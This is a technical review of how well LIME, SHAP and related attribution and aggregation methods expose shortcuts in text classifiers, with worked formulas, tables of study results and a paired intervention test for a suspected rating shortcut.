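$$d=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

LIME did about as well as the new method on AUROC, and both beat integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty text to the real one. The new method did better than LIME on Cohen's $d$.

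The two results are compatible because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 3 already gives an AUROC of 0.98, so raising $d$ to 5 can add only 0.02. The extra distance is still useful in practice, because LIME can put planted and neutral names in the right order but so close together that the cut-off between them must be almost exact, and nobody knows the right cut-off for an unfamiliar shortcut.

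This task was easier than finding a shortcut from scratch, because the researchers told the program which words were the name and compared that name's score with another name's. A planted name could score higher than the neutral one in nearly every review and still not be among the top five words of any. The new method also had an advantage, since its inventors designed it after seeing how GPT-2 processed these same names. They warn that it may work less well for other shortcuts. If a model processes the whole sentence properly, the information about the label may collect at the final full stop, which would then get a high score.

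Switching off the selected heads gave further evidence that they carried the shortcut. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The shortcut still had some effect on negative reviews, where the "good" actor lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 61.8%. Later heads can compensate for disabled ones, so switching heads off may not work as well elsewhere.

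Grunenwald and colleagues later planted the same actor names in 5% of reviews to test a training method meant to make a classifier ignore shortcuts. In that experiment, they measured changes in accuracy and did not use LIME or SHAP.

### "Rating: 4/10"

Eshuijs and colleagues also applied the methods to reviews without a planted name. In one excerpt, the reviewer complains about the acting in a vampire film, calls one actor talentless, and ends with "Rating: 4/10". The new method's top token was "10", with a score of 0.869. LIME's top word was "vampire", at 0.185, and the top word for integrated gradients was "annoy".

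This is the problem we would expect from sporadic words. "Vampire" doesn't indicate whether a film is good. A reader who sees it highlighted might imagine that the classifier has a rule about horror films, or ignore the word, and miss the rating at the end of the text, which works as a shortcut in many other reviews.

But nobody changed the rating in this excerpt to see whether the prediction would change. The insults alone might have been enough for a negative label, in which case LIME's low score for "4/10" would be correct. GPT-2 may not have learned much about ratings, because it trained on two-sentence excerpts and ratings usually come at the end of a review. The two scores are also on different scales, so 0.869 does not mean that "10" mattered nearly five times as much as "vampire".

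GPT-2's reading order could also lead the new method to score "10" above "4". The model processes text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the ones before it. At "4" there is not yet enough text to identify a rating, but by "10" the model has processed the whole rating, so the score of "10" can include information from "4".

Four other negative reviews show how hard it is to judge an explanation by looking at it:

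| Words in the review | LIME's top token | New method's top token |
|---|---|---|
| "If so, then God bless Steve Hawkes" | "then" | "bless" |
| "I had high hopes for this film" | "hopes" | "good" |
| "The blame of this terrible flick lies with the director" | "terrible" | "director" |
| "A complete idiot who's just awkward to watch" | "idiot" | "ino", from "Tarantino" |

The new method looks more sensible in the first review, and LIME does in the last two. But if GPT-2 had learned to associate Tarantino's name with a label, finding "ino" would be more useful. When the researchers counted how often obvious sentiment words appeared among the top five, LIME and the new method tied at 29, and integrated gradients scored 16. Like the comparison with human annotators, this count does not reward a method for exposing an unexpected shortcut.

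### What SHAP gives a planted word

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* measures how well SHAP finds planted shortcuts. The task was to predict a Yelp review's star rating from its text. One shortcut was the word "honestly", which appeared in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. Another used a random choice from "honestly" and 14 phrases with a similar meaning. In another, reviews began with a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo", with countries more common in good reviews and cities more common in bad ones.

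To see whether BERT relied on these patterns, the researchers tested it on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. The SHAP column shows the average score of the planted tokens for the five-star label.

| Planted pattern | SHAP score | SHAP score, weaker correlation | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "honestly" | 1.579 | 0.533 | 63.4% | 36.4% |
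| "honestly" or a similar phrase | 0.332 | 0.080 | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| a country's name | 0.193 | 0.160 | 65.0% | 38.1% |

Other tokens averaged close to zero in every case, so SHAP picked out the planted ones. A reader would easily notice "honestly" in a list of top words.

The result for country names is more troubling. Reversing that pattern lowered BERT's accuracy by 27 points, as much as reversing "honestly" did, but the SHAP score of a country's name was only an eighth as high. Part of the gap arises because the test replaced countries with cities, which had negative scores of their own (−0.111). Adding the two effects still gives only about a fifth of the score of "honestly". SHAP may have assigned some of the credit to other words in the planted sentence, or spread it over the pieces of long names. The size of a token's average score was a poor guide to how much damage the shortcut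 could do.

A reader would also see a different country name each time. "Austria" might score high in one review and "Peru" in another, and each would look like a sporadic token unless the reader thought to group countries.

Some of the shortcuts in this study have no token to highlight. The researchers had reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, depending on the rating. BERT's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 33.3% when they reversed the pattern. They did not run SHAP on these reviews, and it is hard to see what they could have learned about a style from a score for each word.

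*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compared LIME and SHAP directly, but on a different task. It used a pointing game, which checks whether an explanation points to the correct part of a constructed text. Across three detectors, SHAP was right 69.2% of the time and LIME 54.6%. Both figures are far below LIME's near-perfect results on single made-up tokens, though the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

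### Larger language models

Larger models use shortcuts too. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, reversing the "honestly" pattern cut the F1 score of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters from 0.72 to 0.16, a bigger fall than BERT's. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters lost only about 0.10. The researchers ran SHAP on BERT and on a version of BERT retrained to resist shortcuts, but not on the Llama models. Few studies appear to have planted shortcuts in larger language models and tested whether SHAP's word scores find them, so the evidence has to come from related work.

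The closest study is *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), on hate speech detection. It tested whether explanations reveal a bias that a model already has, rather than one the researchers planted. The models were BERT (about 0.1 billion parameters), a similar model, and three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Each text mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or women. To measure the bias in a prediction, they replaced the group with each of the alternatives in turn and recorded how much the probability changed:

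$$\text{IU}(x)=\left|f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}f\!\left(x^{(g')}\right)\right|$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group in the original text, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same text about group $g'$. They then compared this value with the attribution scores of the words that name the group. If the scores are useful for spotting bias, these words should score high in the texts where swapping them changes the prediction most.

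Some methods worked well, and the best were gradient norms and occlusion, which removes one word at a time. On one of the larger models, Wang and colleagues split 4,000 predictions into halves by the gradient score of the group words. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 in the low-scoring half. They included Kernel SHAP among the 16 variants they tested but do not list it among the best, and it took far more computation on the larger models.

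The scores were less helpful for choosing the least biased of several models. Swapping the words in a sample of texts ranked the models better than any explanation method did, usually with less computation.

Evidence from inside larger models is weaker still. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features of a language model instead of to words. The researchers then changed each feature's strength and measured the effect on the output. Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. The study did not test how well SHAP scores words, but it is a reason not to assume that results for BERT carry over to larger models.

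Some researchers use SHAP on larger models without such a check. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used Partition SHAP to explain why fine-tuned language models misclassify phishing emails. Without a planted cause, researchers have no known answer to compare the highlighted words with.

### Shortcuts that the investigator does not suspect

All these tests rely on knowing which tokens to check, which real investigators don't know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens without that knowledge. They worked with images and tested neither LIME nor SHAP, so their results bear on text only indirectly.

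They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. A model counted as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the signal's class more than 85% of the time. Normal models used for comparison had to do so less than 10% of the time.

When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, gradient-based explanations usually highlighted it, though they were much less reliable for the blur. They also highlighted the tag for normal models that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the explanations of normal models matched the ideal explanation of a model that relied on the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score near 0, the match was 0.41 to 0.63 for X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for photographs of dogs. Someone who saw the tag highlighted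 could easily have concluded that a normal model relied on it.

They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew the model might rely on a spurious signal and others did not. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that did rely on a spurious signal.

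| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-based highlights | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little less confident, but people who had no warning never clearly rejected the bad model. People who had a warning rejected it only when they saw scores for named concepts, which included the spurious signal. Highlights, the nearest equivalent of LIME and SHAP scores for text, left people undecided with or without a warning.

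*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questioned the general conclusion. It proposed another way to compare explanation methods when the signal is unknown, and argued that some of them may detect it.

An unsuspected shortcut is especially hard to find when its absence causes an error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize sheep by a patch the researchers had added to the training images. The model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard explanation of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, because the image had no patch to highlight.

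The same can happen with text. If a BERT model has learned that every five-star review contains "honestly", it may give a glowing review too few stars because the word is missing. LIME and SHAP score only the words in the review, so they will distribute responsibility for the low rating among those words, and the reader will see a list of words that had nothing to do with the mistake.

### From made-up tokens to real ones

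Tokens such as "#0" are useful in these tests because the right answer is known. No text in the original data contains them, so the rule has no exceptions and the model can learn to follow it completely. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. Some reviewers give a film they enjoyed a 5, for example, and a classifier will weigh the rating against the rest of the review. The results for "honestly" suggest that attribution scores fall quickly as a correlation weakens, and Bastings and colleagues tested only perfect correlations.

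In a separate test, they made the planted label always contradict the original one, so that the rest of the text did not support the shortcut. The results were very similar, although LIME might have been expected to do better because other words could no longer share the credit. This suggests that shared credit alone does not push a dominant single token off the top of the list, though it may do so for a shortcut that is only one influence among many.

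A made-up token is also easy to recognize. Anyone who saw "#0" at the top of an explanation would investigate, whereas an actor's name or "honestly" looks like part of a normal review. Precision measures whether a token reaches the top of the ranking, but a reader still has to realize that it shouldn't be there. LIME's 98% to 100% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical result for a shortcut like "4/10", which is weaker than "#0" and may consist of several tokens.

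## From a few explanations to a statement about the whole model

An explanation can highlight a shortcut only if the explained text contains it. If a shortcut occurs in a share $p$ of all texts, then $n$ texts chosen at random include it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The actors' names that misled GPT-2 occurred in 0.3% of its training reviews. At that rate, a random sample of 50 explanations has only about a 14% chance of including the shortcut, and a 95% chance requires about 1,000 explanations.

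| Prevalence of the shortcut | Chance of meeting it in 50 explanations | Explanations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, like ratings in IMDB reviews | 99.8% | 24 |
| 1% | 39% | about 300 |
| 0.3% | 14% | about 1,000 |

A reader who sees the name once will rarely suspect a rule. The reader needs about 2,100 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing the name in at least three texts. If the name is among the top words in only half of its texts, the reader needs about 4,200 to have the same chance of seeing it highlighted three times. Few people would read that many. The crowd workers who deleted suspect words from the newsgroup classifier spent 3.6 minutes on every ten explanations, so 1,000 would have taken them six hours.

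One way around this is to select the few explanations by a better method than random choice. The other is aggregation, in which a program combines the scores from many local explanations into one ranking for the whole model.

### Choosing which explanations to read

LIME comes with its own procedure for choosing examples, called submodular pick. A program first explains every text in a collection and stores the absolute scores in a table $W$, with a row for each text and a column for each word. Each word $j$ then gets a global importance:

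$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

The user decides how many explanations to read, say ten. The program looks for a set $V$ of ten texts whose explanations cover as much importance as possible:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|W_{ij}|>0 \text{ for some } i\in V\,\bigr]\; I_j$$

A word counts only once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, so the program avoids texts whose explanations repeat the same words. Because finding the best set is impractical for large collections, the program adds one text at a time, always the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

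In the newsgroup experiments, crowd workers saw six explanations from each classifier. They picked the better classifier more often when the program had chosen the texts than when the texts were random. Workers who deleted suspect words also removed more of them when the program had chosen the texts (200 on average, compared with 157 for random texts), and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages.

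The procedure reduces reading but not computation, because LIME must still explain every text before the program can choose among them. It also favours common words. Suppose an actor's name scores 0.30 in 3 of 1,000 texts, and a function word reaches the top ten in 200 of them with a score of 0.02. The name's importance is $\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95$ and the function word's is $\sqrt{4}=2$. Ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100 different words, so a rare name may be left out. The newsgroup test was easy in this respect because "Posting" was far more common than such a name. The test also compared the procedure only with random choice. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that nobody had evaluated the importance formula itself.

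*ExplainReduce* (2025) also reduces many explanations to a few. It keeps a small set of the simple models that explain individual predictions and uses them together to explain the whole classifier.

### What people learn from a few explanations

Reading a few explanations can make people worse at predicting what a classifier will do. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* tested this with detectors that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The participants were 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods.

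Participants first saw some texts with the detector's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on a second set. After seeing explanations for the first set, they predicted the verdicts on the second set again. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each explanation helped them understand why the detector reached its verdict.

| Explanations | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | Average rating |
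|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

LIME got the highest rating, but people did clearly worse only after seeing its explanations ($p=0.006$). The changes for SHAP and Anchors were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw LIME's explanations also agreed more than the others that they now understood how the detector worked and that the explanations would help them in the second round.

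The researchers suspect this has to do with length, because LIME showed only ten words while SHAP showed a score for every word. They could not check, since each participant saw only one method. LIME's scores may also have been poor. The researchers used at most 1,000 masked copies per text, and five runs on the same text barely agreed (0.136 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In the pointing game, LIME did no better than random scores.

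This is some evidence that readers treat top words as signs of a rule. If the participants had ignored the highlighted words, their accuracy should have stayed about the same. They probably inferred rules that the detector did not follow. However, the participants were not asked what those rules were, and 36 people divided among three methods is a small sample. The study also did not plant a shortcut, so it cannot show whether false rules made anyone overlook a real shortcut.

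### Sums favour common words, averages favour rare ones

Aggregation removes the need to read thousands of explanations, but someone has to decide how to combine their scores. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes two opposite ways this goes wrong.

For a word $w$ and a class $c$, let $A^+$ be the number of times the word scores high in texts that the classifier assigns to $c$, and $A^-$ the number of times it occurs in those texts without scoring high. The scores come from Anchors rather than LIME or SHAP. An occurrence of a word scores high if the classifier's prediction stays the same with at least a set probability when that word is kept in place and a language model replaces other words. The same formulas work for LIME and SHAP once someone has chosen a cut-off for "high".

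LIME's importance formula then becomes a square-root count. The obvious alternative, which van der Linden and colleagues proposed, is an average over the word's occurrences:

$$G_{\text{sq}}=\sqrt{A^+},\qquad G_{\text{av}}=\frac{A^+}{A^++A^-}$$

The average is the word's consistency within one predicted class. The count reflects prevalence as well as consistency.

Because local scores are noisy, a word such as "the" will sometimes score high by accident, and it is so common that these accidents add up to a large count. Averaging over a word's occurrences fixes this, but then a word that occurs once and happens to score high gets an average of 1.

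Mor and colleagues propose a third score that tries to subtract the noise. They imagine that each high-scoring position in a text is genuine with probability $\alpha$ and an accident otherwise. Genuine positions contain words drawn from an unknown distribution $q$. Accidents, and all positions that do not score high, contain words drawn from a background distribution $p$. The word's share of all high scores should therefore be $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p$. Its share of the occurrences that do not score high provides an estimate of $p$, and solving for $q$ gives

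$$G_{\text{pr}}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

Consider a toy corpus with three words, where the classifier receives "4/10" as a single token:

| Word | High scores / occurrences | Square-root count | Average | Probabilistic score, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 / 10,000 | **10** | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 4/10 | 48 / 60 | 6.9 | 0.8 | **0.64** |
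| Hawkes | 1 / 1 | 1 | **1** | 0.01 |

Each formula ranks a different word first, and only the probabilistic score ranks the rating, "4/10", first. There are 149 high scores, and with $\alpha=0.5$ this score treats half of them, 74.5, as accidents. "The" makes up 99.9% of the occurrences that do not score high, so it should account for 74.4 of the accidents. That leaves 25.6 of its 100 high scores as genuine, or 34% of the 74.5 genuine high scores. "4/10" should produce almost no accidents, so it keeps nearly all of its 48 high scores.

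This result depends on $\alpha$, which the user has to guess. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.65, "the" returns to first place. The score is also low for rare shortcuts. If the toy corpus included an actor's name that scored high in all three of its occurrences, the name would get about 0.04, far below "the". A high probabilistic score means a word accounts for many of the classifier's predictions. For a rare word, reporting the number of occurrences and the consistency separately is more informative.

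### Using the other classes

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest another way to demote words like "the", which is to check whether a word's high scores all support the same class. They work out each word's share of importance in each class, $h_c$, and then the entropy of those shares:

$$H=-\sum_c h_c\log h_c$$

A word's entropy is 0 if all its importance falls in one class and highest if its importance is spread evenly across the classes. The word's square-root count is multiplied by a weight that falls from 1 at the lowest entropy in the vocabulary to 0 at the highest.

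Suppose "the" also scores high 100 times in positive reviews, while "4/10" and "Hawkes" score high only in negative ones. "The" now has the highest entropy and a weight of 0, and the other two words have a weight of 1. The ranking becomes "4/10" (6.9), "Hawkes" (1) and "the" (0), as desired. The weighting works only if accidental high scores are spread across the classes. In Mor and colleagues' experiments, most words scored high in at most one class, so nearly all had low entropy and the weights changed little.

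### How the formulas performed

Mor and colleagues compared the formulas on tweets about the coronavirus, tweets about a documentary, and two sets of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or not. The main results are for DeBERTa, a successor of BERT, and the texts had at most 200 characters. For each formula, they took the 20 top words for a class and removed them from the texts one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. They then measured the average drop in the probability of the class:

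$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{k+1}\;\underset{d}{\text{avg}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl[f(d)-f(d^{\,i})\bigr]$$

Here $k$ is 20, $f(d)$ is the probability of the class for text $d$, and $d^{\,i}$ is $d$ without the top $i$ words. A larger value means the list contains words that matter to many predictions.

The average did worst. The probabilistic score did best at the start of the curve, but the square-root count and its entropy-weighted version came close to it overall. The word lists differed more. For Amazon toy reviews that the model classified as genuine, the lists from the averages included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The square-root list included "the", "to" and "was" along with "broke" and "disappointment". The probabilistic list also included "broke" and "disappointment", as well as "waste" and "price", but it still contained "it" and "would". For positive coronavirus tweets, "corona"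 was in the top 20 by square-root count and around 750th by the probabilistic score.

Van der Linden and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about averages. They used LIME on two text classification tasks, and according to Mor and colleagues, the average was their best formula for two classes. The results probably conflict because the two tests measure different things. Van der Linden and colleagues removed from each text the highest-ranked of its own words, so a word that occurs only once could still affect the result. Mor and colleagues removed one fixed list of 20 words from all the texts, and a list of words that each occur only once leaves most texts unchanged.

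Mor and colleagues also wrote short sentences around some of the top words and appended each sentence to every text with the opposite label. "It is just a small item" reduced accuracy by 60%, and the same sentence with "usual" instead of "small" reduced it by 8%. Mentioning "crude oil prices" reduced it by 57%, compared with 7% for "oil prices". They wrote these few sentences by hand, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but the results confirm that the model reacts to some words that have little to do with the label.

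Explaining every text takes a lot of computation. Running the released version of Anchors on 10,000 texts took almost two days. Mor and colleagues made the aggregation up to 30 times faster, partly by accepting less certainty about each individual explanation. The final list was usually no worse and sometimes better, presumably because random errors in single explanations cancel out over thousands of texts.

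### When positive and negative scores cancel

LIME and SHAP scores can be positive or negative, so averaging them can make an important word look unimportant. In the earlier example, "not" scored −1 as often as +1, so its signed average is 0. The token "10" would also average 0 if it scored −0.5 in low ratings and +0.5 in equally many high ones.

The SHAP package avoids this by ranking features by their mean absolute score. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues examine what this mean leaves out. All ten machine-learning developers they first interviewed used such rankings in their work, and some knew that the mean hides features that are rare but have a large influence when present. For text, if absent words count as zero, the mean equals a word's prevalence times its average absolute score where it appears. An actor's name that scores 0.30 in 0.3% of reviews then gets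 0.0009, a tenth of the 0.009 for a function word that scores 0.01 in 90% of them.

Okeson and colleagues suggest showing other summaries alongside the mean, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest score. A rare name with a strong effect would stand out for its wide range, but so would any word with a single outlying score, so it is also necessary to check how often the high scores occur. When seven developers compared several rankings side by side, they became less certain that they understood the model, which may well have been appropriate. They also worried about how long the comparison would take.

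In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared local SHAP scores with signed averages, using features inside GPT-2 instead of words. The researchers split the values in one layer of GPT-2 into 32,768 features, only a small share of which are active in any one sentence. They trained small classifiers to predict sentiment from these features and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the prediction. Then they switched features off one at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's own tendency to predict "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

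For each of 100 sentences, they checked how well the measured effects matched local scores from that sentence and global scores, which were signed averages over 2,000 sentences. Many features that rank high globally are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing, so the local scores seemed far better at first. The table therefore gives the average rank correlations for active features only.

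| Small classifier | What the scores should predict | Local SHAP | Global SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | size of the effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | direction of the effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | size of the effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | direction of the effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The global scores were better than the local ones at predicting which features had large effects, clearly so for the neural network, but they tended to get the direction wrong. For the linear classifier, this is probably because SHAP measures each feature's value against its average, here taken from 100 background sentences. Over 2,000 similar sentences, the differences from that average nearly cancel, whatever the feature's coefficient, and the sign of the remainder depends largely on how the 2,000 sentences happen to differ from the 100. Averaging only over sentences in which the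 feature is active should preserve the direction. The same should hold for averaging a word's scores only over the texts that contain it.

The experiment covered one small model, one layer and one task, and even the better correlations are modest.

### Grouping explanations before combining them

"Not" looks unreliable across all reviews, but it scores −1 in every review that contains "not good". Combining scores within one kind of context can therefore reveal a rule that doesn't show up in an overall average.

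In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) combine explanations for a detector of chatbots that pose as customers. They divide each message by dialogue act, which is what the customer is doing with the words, such as stating a travel date or asking for a hotel in a certain area. Then they aggregate a variant of SHAP scores separately for each act. When customers state what they need, phrases like "any recommendations?" count as evidence of a machine, and personal details such as "my wife" count as evidence of a human.

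Yuan and colleagues compared word lists made for each dialogue act with a single list for the whole collection by removing each list's top words from messages. Removing words from the dialogue-act lists had a larger effect on two datasets, for both classes and with two aggregation formulas, one of them from Mor and colleagues. Some of this advantage comes from the test itself, because a list made for one kind of message is more likely to contain words that appear in a given message of that kind.

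In a survey of 13 people, respondents preferred the full EMMM reports to a plain list of scores in 69% of their answers. The reports also explained the verdict in sentences and pictures, so we can't tell how much of this preference came from grouping. People may also prefer an explanation without understanding the detector any better. In the earlier detector study, LIME had the highest ratings and the worst results.

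Ebert and colleagues derive the groups from the explanations. They represent each text by a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, fill in the scores of the five highest-scoring tokens and set the rest to zero. A standard clustering algorithm then groups texts with similar lists. Two reviews share a group if the classifier seems to have relied on the same tokens, even if the reviews have little else in common. The scores are gradient norms, which had done well at finding planted shortcuts in BERT.

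They first tested the method on sentences with a planted two-token shortcut. One group contained all 227 sentences with the shortcut and no others. Then they took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative and divided them into five groups. In four groups, the top words were terms like "terrible", "worst" and "boring". In the fifth, the top words were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

The fifth group made up 5% of the sample, and 98% of its reviews contained a numerical rating. The program found this group without instructions to look for ratings, but the group included only half of the 245 reviews that had one. Most of the others had at most one digit among their top five tokens, so the rating had not scored high. Grouping the reviews by which words correlate with the label did not work, because a digit such as "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews. Grouping them by integrated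 gradients did not work either, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the scores.

For a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, a map of the same kind of lists showed a tight group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". Wikipedia's software had generated these comments, and they made up just over 1% of the test set. Someone reading 50 random explanations would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them.

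A user can also start from one puzzling explanation and use the lists to find similar ones. For example, BERT classified a harmless comment as toxic, with "ck" as the top token, which looks sporadic in isolation. The nearest training comments with the same top token contained swear words that users had broken up with spaces or punctuation, so BERT had probably learned "ck" as a sign of swearing. Ebert and colleagues found a plausible reason like this for 22 of 28 surprising mistakes. They found reasons for 20 when they searched by correlated words instead, so most of the benefit may come from looking at similar texts, however they are found.

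Grouping explanations also works for audio. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that looks for sounds that recur across explanations of an audio classifier and has people check the results. In recordings selected to contain a known correlation, this exposed a classifier that used laughter to recognize applause.

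### Scoring named properties of a text

A pattern such as the number of paragraphs is not a property of any single word, so no list of top words will include it. One solution is to build a classifier on named properties of texts and use SHAP to score those properties.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on 30 such properties, including sentence length, spelling and grammar mistakes, and how much a text shrinks when compressed. On PAN CLEF, the first of the two public collections they used, their best detector reached an F1 score of 97.3, second on the competition's leaderboard.

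For detectors trained on PAN CLEF, SHAP ranked the diversity of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, as the most important property. For those trained on COLING, it ranked the number of paragraphs first and the compression ratio second. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors relied on features of the datasets rather than a general signature of machine writing. Consistent with this, the F1 score of one detector trained on PAN CLEF fell from 96.9 on that collection to 67.2 on COLING. However, detectors trained on COLING did about as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING.

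A cue such as paragraph count can harm people. Human texts that the COLING detector classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs. Those it mistook for machine writing had a median of one, as did the machine texts it caught. In a test on 10,000 texts, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Pasting an essay without its line breaks could apparently make a student's writing look more like a machine's, though the researchers did not test this by changing only the line breaks.

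The finding on part-of-speech diversity is harder to interpret. The paper defines this diversity as an entropy, which cannot exceed about 5.6 bits even with 50 grammatical categories, but it reports averages of about 2.2 for PAN CLEF and about 12 for COLING. If the two collections were measured on different scales, a detector trained on one would do badly on the other for that reason alone. The result for paragraphs does not have this problem.

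SHAP can score only the properties that someone thought to include. Its scores also apply only to these detectors, so they do not show that a BERT-based detector uses paragraph breaks too.

### What aggregation cannot repair

Averaging reduces errors that differ from text to text. If each score has a random error of 0.006, the average over 10,000 texts has an error of only 0.00006. But if the explanation method also scores the last full stop of every text 0.01 too high, that error is still 0.01 after averaging, and with so little random variation left, it looks like a firm result. Kamp and colleagues found preferences for certain tokens and positions in all six methods they tested. Such a shared error may have contributed to the function words among LIME's most frequent tokens in the clinical notes.

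Comparing several explanation methods is only a partial safeguard, because methods that share an error can give similar results that are all wrong. In the October 2026 study of SHAP, the rankings of three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network, but only weakly with the measured effects.

Redundant cues cause another error that explanations share. If a rating usually appears with other negative cues, its Shapley value is low in nearly every review, so its average is low too. In this case the highest value would be more informative than the average, because it would come from a review in which the rating was the only cue.

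Most aggregation formulas also treat each word separately. In the experiment with planted country names, the model had learned one pattern, but each name was a separate entry. Suppose 100 countries each score high in 8 of 10 reviews. Together they have 800 high scores and a square-root count of 28, but each name alone has a square-root count of only 2.8 and would rank well below "the" in the toy corpus. Someone who already suspects that countries matter can easily add the names together.

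Mor and colleagues leave phrases to future work because there are so many candidates. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. Clustering finds some combinations without a list of candidates, but Ebert and colleagues' lists ignore word order, text length and token position. Finding those kinds of patterns requires a different search. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to propose patterns as small yes-or-no programs that can run on every text.

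## Checking a suspected shortcut by searching for rules and intervening

Combining scores from many texts gives a better list of suspected shortcuts, but it does not confirm any of them. Confirming one requires finding out whether the pattern changes the classifier's predictions wherever it occurs, not just which words mattered in one text. The direct way to do this is to alter the pattern in many texts and compare the predictions before and after.

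### A paired test

Suppose an analyst suspects that a sentiment classifier uses low ratings such as "4/10". The analyst collects reviews that contain one, deletes the rating from each, checks that the rest is still clearly negative, and runs both versions through the classifier. Six made-up reviews might give these probabilities of "negative":

| Review | With the rating | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
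| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.74 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.40 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

Write $x_i$ for an original review, $x_i'$ for its edited version and $f$ for the probability of "negative". The average change and its test statistic are

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i')-f(x_i)\bigr],\qquad t=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

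where $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes. Here the average is −0.11, $s$ is 0.117 and $t$ is −2.3. With only six pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.01, so the ratings might have no effect at all. Sixty reviews with the same average and spread would narrow it to between −0.14 and −0.08.

Comparing each review with itself removes most of the irrelevant variation. Some of these reviews are much more negative than others, but that difference cancels in the subtraction. It would not cancel if the analyst compared reviews with ratings to different reviews without them, and people who include ratings may also write differently in general. A count of changed labels would include only the fifth review, whereas averaging the probabilities also captures the 19-point drop in the second review's probability.

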